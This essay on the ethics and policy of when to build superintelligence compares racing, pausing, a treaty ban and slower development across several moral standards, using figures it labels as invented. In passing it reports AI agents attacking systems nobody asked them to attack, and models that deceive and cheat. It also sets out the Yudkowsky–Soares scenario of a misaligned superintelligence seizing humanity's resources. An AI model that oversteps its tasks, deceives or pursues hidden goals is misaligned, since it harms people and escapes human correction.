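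Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument applies whether or not there are objective moral facts. If such facts exist, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If they don't exist, people who start with different values have no common answer to find. Either way, the argument relies on their claim that the best futures are a narrow target. If thousands of different societies would be almost equally good, people could disagree a great deal and still do well.

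Agreement may also be unnecessary if people can trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary human life, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly what they want. Forethought considers this kind of compromise the most likely way to reach a mostly great future. But it works only if the minority still has something to bargain with, which an early seizure of power could prevent. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, which would mean we are far from viatopia.

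### Moving from an unjust society to a just one

Political philosophers studied the same problem long before superintelligence became a practical concern. Rawls thought a theory of justice should first describe a just society and then ask how an unjust one could become just. *Burdened Societies and Transitional Justice* notes that he said little about the second task except that policies should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective.

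In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), A. John Simmons develops John Rawls's requirements that a policy be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. An effective policy has to bring society closer to full justice over time, so a reform that helps now but blocks a larger one later may fail. For example, a government might pay workers displaced by AI a small pension on condition that they give up any claim to a share in AI companies' profits. The pension is politically possible and would relieve poverty at once, but if it removed the public pressure that would have won everyone a share, Simmons would have grounds to oppose it. Yet a policy that wrongs people fails the test of moral permissibility, however effective it is.

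Allen Buchanan applies a similar requirement to the goal itself. In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), he argues that an ideal must be morally accessible, meaning that people can reach it from where they are without unacceptable wrongs. By this standard, a world in which everyone is prosperous and free is not a suitable goal if the only way to reach it is to imprison a million opponents, even if it would be excellent to live in. Someone who judges a transition only by its endpoint cannot apply this requirement, because it depends on how the endpoint is reached.

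Gerald Gaus thought that pursuing an ideal raises a harder problem, even when nobody does anything impermissible. Institutions affect one another, so two reforms that are good separately can be bad together. For example, a high tax on AI companies might pay for good public services, and letting companies move abroad freely might increase trade, but a country that did both might lose the companies and the tax revenue. A society can therefore reach a point where every small change makes it worse, although a very different society would be better. In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, Gaus (2018) calls the resulting dilemma between local improvements in justice and the pursuit of ideal justice "The Choice".

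We also know much less about societies very different from our own than about similar ones. Suppose a country scores 50 for justice. A modest reform would certainly raise the score to 60 permanently. Pursuing the ideal would first lower it to 30, and the country would then either reach 100 or remain stuck. Pursuing the ideal gives a better expected long-run score only if the chance of success is above 43%, even ignoring the years spent at 30. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in institutions nobody has ever tried. The Niskanen Center gives Lenin as an example of someone who accepted such a gamble. Tens of millions of people died under governments that shared this thinking, and none of those governments created the society they had promised.

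The two aims don't always conflict. Teaching every child to read improves a country now and helps it towards almost any ideal. Gaus's problem arises when reaching an ideal requires making things worse first.

### What if we knew the destination?

Some reasons to care about the path would disappear if we knew for certain which final world was best. We would no longer need a long reflection about values, or need to keep other futures open in case we had chosen wrongly. But we would still need to know how to reach that world.

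*Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens, 2026) uses computer simulations to compare two strategies. Each simulated society moves step by step across a landscape of possible social arrangements, some better than others. Problem-solvers move to better neighbouring arrangements and stop when there are none. Idealists know where the best arrangement is and head towards it. At each step, they consider the three neighbouring arrangements closest to it and choose the best of those. In a second experiment, some arrangements are impossible to realise and block movement across the landscape.

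| | Idealists | Problem-solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the ideal, no obstacles | 100% | 35% |
| Reach the ideal, with obstacles | 67% | 31% |
| Average final value with obstacles (ideal = 100) | About 79 | About 70 |
| Steps that make things worse, with obstacles | 19% | None |
| End below where they started, with obstacles | 6% | None |

Knowing which society is best helps a great deal, but it doesn't make it safe to head straight for it. Idealists spend 12% of their time below their starting point even when nothing blocks their way. When about a third of arrangements are impossible, only 39% of idealists reach the ideal, and 13% end up worse off than they started. If a step takes a generation, as Hankins and colleagues suggest it might, some successful idealists impose serious losses on several generations. These percentages come from abstract landscapes and aren't forecasts.

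Suppose we were also certain of arriving. If every available route led to the same world, as the agreed, rushed and seized routes do, only the path could give us a reason to prefer one. Judging by the path would conflict with judging by the destination only if a harsh route were the only way to reach the best world. A total utilitarian would then take that route if the future were long enough. Buchanan and Simmons would still refuse it if it required unacceptable wrongs, because certainty about the result doesn't make a policy permissible. Popper also had an objection that didn't depend on ignorance, which was that every generation, including the living, has a claim not to be made unhappy where this can be avoided.

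Certainty about the destination would also make some hardships harder to excuse. A government can compensate people immediately by borrowing against future gains, if lenders expect those gains. If everyone knew the gains were coming, a government that still left people destitute couldn't blame uncertainty.

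## How does the choice change what should be done?

No government or AI company has that kind of certainty, so each has to choose a strategy by weighing the chances. Developers could race to superintelligence and launch it as soon as it works, or build it just as fast but wait some months before launching it. Governments could ban it by treaty for a few decades, or allow slower development over about ten years, with legislatures approving the main steps and the winners compensating the losers. They could also entrust all development to one actor, such as a single national project, which would have no rivals to race against.

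The figures in the first table are invented. The chance of a good end is what remains after subtracting the chances of extinction and lasting tyranny. The last column also accounts for people who die before the launch, which is about 0.8% of everyone now alive each year, or a quarter over thirty years.

| Strategy | Years to launch | Extinction | Lasting tyranny | Good end | Person now alive reaches it |
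|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 71% |
| Build fast, pause briefly | 3 | 10% | 6% | 84% | 82% |
| Long pause by treaty | 30 | 4% | 4% | 92% | 69% |
| Slower, with shared gains | 10 | 9% | 3% | 88% | 81% |
| One trusted actor | 5 | 7% | 15% | 78% | 75% |

With these figures, the standards rank the strategies as follows.

| Strategy | Endpoint-only | Whole path, people now alive | Whole path, everyone | Process-sensitive | What would reverse the verdicts |
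|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5th: highest risk | 4th: early cures, but too many failures | 5th: risk outweighs early cures | 4th: nobody is asked | A more reckless rival is about to launch |
| Build fast, pause briefly | 3rd: pause halves the extinction risk | 1st: few die waiting | 3rd: 10% is still a lot | 3rd: some time to consult | Developers don't stop when the system is ready |
| Long pause by treaty | 1st: best chance of a good end | 5th: a quarter die waiting | 1st: later lives outweigh those deaths | 2nd: governments agree, but patients may object | Secret projects continue (if 1st or 2nd); ordinary medicine cures ageing (if 5th) |
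| Slower, with shared gains | 2nd: fairly safe, least tyranny | 2nd: safer, but more die waiting | 2nd: fairly safe | 1st: people vote and losers are paid | Going slower brings no extra safety |
| One trusted actor | 4th: may keep power for good | 3rd: quick, but may mistreat people | 4th: may keep power for good | 5th: everyone else loses their say | Strong checks make it give power back |

The long pause falls from first place to last when only people now alive count. If ordinary medicine kept deaths among them to 5% over the thirty years, 87% would reach a good end and the pause would be their best choice too. For them, building fast and pausing beats slower development by only one point, so they should prefer slower development if they doubt that companies will pause.

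Counting everyone ranks the options in the same order, again, as counting only the end. If each living person who reaches the good world gains as much as one future life is worth, the treaty is better than slower development as long as more than about 24 billion people are still to come.

The case for racing depends mostly on what rivals would do. If another country would launch in two years regardless of what anyone else did, with a 40% risk of extinction, everyone would still face that risk under a treaty it ignored. The case against relying on a single trusted actor depends on the 15% chance of tyranny. If outside checks cut that chance to 3%, this strategy would be best for people now alive.

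### An 80% plan against a 77% plan

Suppose a government can either impose a plan that has an 80% chance of a good end or follow one that has broad public agreement but only a 77% chance, because reaching agreement takes time and requires compromises. If a good end is worth 100 points and a bad end is worth 0, the plans' expected scores are 80 and 77. The government should choose the agreed plan if consent itself is worth more than 3 points.

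The value of 3 percentage points depends on how many lives are at stake. If a bad end would kill all eight billion living people, 3 points represent 240 million lives in expectation. Someone who values consent at 100 million lives should then accept the imposed plan. The same person should choose the agreed plan if a bad end would kill fewer than about 3.3 billion people. If a bad end would prevent 10¹⁴ future lives, 3 points represent three trillion lives, and hardly anyone would give consent a fixed value that high.

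The value of consent may instead grow with the importance of the decision. If someone thinks a good world is 5% less good when imposed by force than when reached by agreement, the imposed plan scores 76, which is below the other plan's 77 however large the future is. The two plans tie if the reduction is 3.75%.

An endpoint-only evaluator may also prefer the agreed plan, because some bad ends are worse than others. Suppose the agreed plan can fail only through extinction, while the imposed plan has a 5% chance of ending in a permanent tyranny as bad as the good end is good. That risk lowers the imposed plan's score by 5 points, to 75. The government also produced the estimates itself, and if it overrated its own plan by 4 points, the agreed plan scores higher even before counting the risk of tyranny.

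### How much time is there to consult anyone?

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that there may be very little time. METR's main measure is an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. As Lorica notes, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

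Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working to explain the acceleration in METR's assessment. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms, and METR doesn't attribute the acceleration to computing power. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast for the total rate to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes about nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder to make, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation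 gives superintelligence within a year.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that time is running out, but points out that the companies could stop, that others could stop them, and that the estimates may be wrong.

Public decisions usually take much longer than a year. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, forty months after the European Commission proposed it. At twice the old pace, forty months would bring as much progress as nearly seven years used to. A race would leave no time for a law like that, and a pause of a few months before launch would allow only a short convention or a referendum at most. People who want legislatures to approve each large step therefore need development to slow down first.

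Voters would also need better information. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anyone who wants a slower race should sympathise with that reason, but the redactions leave voters to judge the pace without the best evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

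### The companies' case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asks the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

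Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. Amodei's plan has three parts:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
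- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The essay argues for going slower mainly on grounds of safety, which someone who counts only existing people can accept, and mentions public deliberation as a further benefit. A two-year delay would mean at most about 124 million deaths that superintelligence might have prevented, or 1.5% of everyone alive. The delay would save more of these people than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Amodei also has a personal reason to take the harm of delay seriously, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

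Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement on the same day, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was speeding up while its head called for a slowdown. This may be hypocrisy, but we would also expect it if each company would prefer that everyone slow down but fears being the only one to do so. In July, senior employees of several laboratories had signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking governments to support a global effort.

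Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed the plan. A slowdown could protect the leading company's position even if the company's motives were sincere. The objection is mainly about who decides. Someone who cares only about results could set it aside if the companies chose the right pace, but would still have reason to worry that they would choose the pace that suited them.

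### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers trace the coordination to the July statement. They don't object if a company slows down on its own. According to the Associated Press, they also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

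On a whole-path evaluation, the loss to subscribers counts, but it is tiny compared with the benefit of even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The lawyers' stronger argument is that rival companies shouldn't settle such an important question privately. However, the public was no more involved in choosing the faster pace. The court will have to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

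The law thus lets a company slow down alone, which is costly and may achieve little, but may forbid the joint slowdown that could work. In his essay, Amodei asks the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, although Reuters reported in November that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

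### The case for a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that pacing is not enough. Developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals line by line, so its goals may still be quite different from the ones they intended. A superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the resources people need to live and would be able to take them, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

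*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes a treaty proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, under which nations would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, though Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced people. Under a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and tracks AI chips to catch cheating.

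Yudkowsky and Soares can reach their conclusion without an impersonal view. In Bostrom's simplest model, people now alive should prefer never launching to launching today once the risk passes 97%, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is higher. Their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore mostly about facts. If safety research could bring the risk down to 10% within a decade, people now alive would have little reason to support a ban that lasted the rest of their lives.

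### How a pause could backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause later. If campaigners fail and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to them. Hasty rules may produce paperwork without making anything safer. Development may move underground or to less careful countries, or from companies to armed forces with less oversight. A campaign may alert governments to the strategic value of AI and intensify their rivalry. Countries may cheat on an agreement or go to war over accusations of cheating.

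A pause may also cause a recession, which would make people more inclined to fight over what remains. The pause would prolong the danger from existing AI and from other threats that better AI could reduce. Governments may build a system of control to enforce the pause and become more totalitarian. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. Some activists may turn violent, and the debate may become too polarised for careful policy. AI companies may unite to play down the risks and push safety researchers aside. A short pause may become permanent.

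Bostrom gives no probabilities, and several of these dangers could also arise without a pause. Governments already know that AI has military uses, and a race can also shift work to the armed forces. Careful design of a pause can reduce some of the dangers. An end date makes a permanent ban less likely, and limits on chip production reduce the leap after the pause ends. The danger that enforcement leads to tyranny is harder to reduce by design, and it should worry both people who judge only the endpoint and people who also judge the path.

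Bostrom thinks the kind of pause matters a great deal. A company that is ahead can use its lead to take extra precautions. This pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so a company with a three-month lead can pause for only three months. A national moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of bureaucracy or a military exemption. A worldwide ban leaves fewer places for work to continue, which also makes it the most likely to become permanent. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries might instead suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

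Supporters of racing doubt that China would keep such an agreement. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives some reasons to think an agreement could hold. Leaders who are already powerful have little reason to gamble on an economy that doubles every six months. Each side would probably discover through spying if the other sped up, so both could slow down step by step and respond to cheating. The leading country could also promise to share its gains, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous prize is better than an 80% chance of all of it. But laws against software progress would be hard to enforce, and a rival might need to cheat only briefly to pull ahead.

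### What should people work on besides speed?

Governments also have to decide how to divide money between safety research and help for people whom AI harms. Suppose $10 billion could pay $1,000 each to ten million workers who have lost their jobs, or fund research that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. In expectation, the research would save eight of the people now alive, so someone who counts only existing people should choose the payments. If 10¹⁴ people are yet to come, the research would save 100,000 lives in expectation, and someone who counts everyone should choose it. Someone who judges only the endpoint would also choose the research, unless the payments made desperate people much less likely to support a dictator.

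If the same money lowered the risk by a full percentage point, people who count only the living should choose the research too. Someone who also cares about the path might still insist on compensating the workers, because society owes it to them.

All the standards support preventing a small group from taking power, but the methods can conflict. Forethought suggests training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and limiting what even senior executives can do with the models. Strong security against theft helps keep AI away from autocracies, but it can also leave a few insiders in control. Faster development in democracies might prevent a foreign dictatorship from dominating the world, but it might also intensify the race. A coalition of democracies that shared control would be less likely than a single country to turn autocratic,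 though it would probably act more slowly.

Forethought also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. The countries that founded the satellite organisation Intelsat began with interim agreements and replaced them with permanent ones nine years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. For AI, an expiry date would give later voters a say, and it would also help someone who judges only the endpoint and fears locking in a mistake. It might do little good if whoever controlled the AI was by then powerful enough to ignore it.

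### Do long-run risks distract from present harms?

In a 2023 statement answering a call for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the attention given to imagined future AI. They pointed to harms companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes it easier to forget that companies build these systems and are responsible for them.

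In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they oppose drastic restrictions that would leave AI in fewer hands. METR's findings make slow progress inside the laboratories look much less likely, but they don't show how quickly hospitals or courts will change. The gap between extra coding and extra software releases suggests that adoption can lag well behind what the models can do.

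Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern overall. But the two causes can still compete for legislators' limited time and governments' limited budgets, even if the public can care about both.

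The two causes also overlap, because a catastrophe could kill people now alive, and independent audits can uncover both a discriminatory hiring system and a model with hidden goals. They conflict when money can go to only one of them, as with the $10 billion in the earlier example. A critic who gives future people little weight, or who thinks the estimated reduction in risk is worthless, has a good reason to spend it on the workers.

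### Acting without knowing which standard is right

Few people are certain about population ethics or the value of consent, but they still have to act. One approach is to maximise expected moral value. A person judges how likely each standard is to be correct, multiplies that probability by an option's value under that standard, and adds up the results. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that consent is worth nothing in itself and a 50% chance that it is worth 10 points. Its expected worth is 5 points, which is more than the 3-point gap between the plans, so the agreed 77% plan beats the 80% plan. The agreed plan would win whenever the probability that consent is worth 10 points was above 30%.

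When the standards disagree about the size of the stakes, the method strongly favors the one with the larger stakes. On a standard that counts 10¹⁴ future people, the imposed plan is better by three trillion lives. On one that counts only the living and gives consent 10 points, the agreed plan is better by 7 points, or 560 million lives. A person who gave the first standard a probability of just one in 5,000 would then have to choose the imposed plan. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord found a similar effect in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017), where the total view tends to dominate in large populations even for people who think it is probably false. Rescaling the standards can give them equal influence, but there is no agreed way to do it.

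Nick Bostrom proposed a "moral parliament" in 2009 as another way to limit such dominance. In this imaginary parliament, each standard gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose 45 delegates represent standards dominated by the far future, 30 represent standards that count only people now alive, and 25 represent standards that give weight to process. If each delegate votes for a favourite from the five strategies, the treaty gets 45 votes, building fast and pausing gets 30, and slower development gets 25. But in direct votes, slower development would beat the treaty by 55 to 45 and building fast and pausing by 70 to 30.

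A group with 51 delegates could ignore the rest. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates bargain as if an option with 51% of the votes had only a 51% chance of winning, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Delegates for the far future might then accept more public consultation in exchange for stricter safety tests. The method has no exact rules for the bargaining, and people can change the result by dividing moral views into parties differently.

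A third approach is to adopt fixed constraints, such as never seizing power and never building secret loyalties into an AI. People may adopt them because they think such acts are wrong whatever the consequences, or because they distrust their own calculations, especially when they calculate that they should be in charge, as with the pivotal acts that some AI researchers have considered. In the 80-against-77 example, a strict constraint against imposing plans would lead to 240 million more expected deaths if the estimates were right. A weaker version could allow an exception for gains above, say, 20 percentage points if an outside body checked the estimate.

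### Measures that several standards support

People who disagree about the ideal pace can still agree on much of what should be done. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside companies lets developers launch sooner if a system proves safe and wait if it doesn't, which helps both people alive today and later generations. It also serves people who care about the path itself, as long as companies can't redact the evidence that legislators need.

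Ordinary medical research, including research with specialised AI, reduces the harm that any delay would do to people now alive. Systems for tracking chips and verifying that data centres are idle would let governments pause later without committing them to a pause now. The same systems could help an oppressive government, so they need legal limits from the start. Legislatures can also pass income support before large numbers of workers need it, with payments that begin automatically when employment falls. Even someone who wants to race could support these payments, because workers who know they will have an income have less reason to block the technology.
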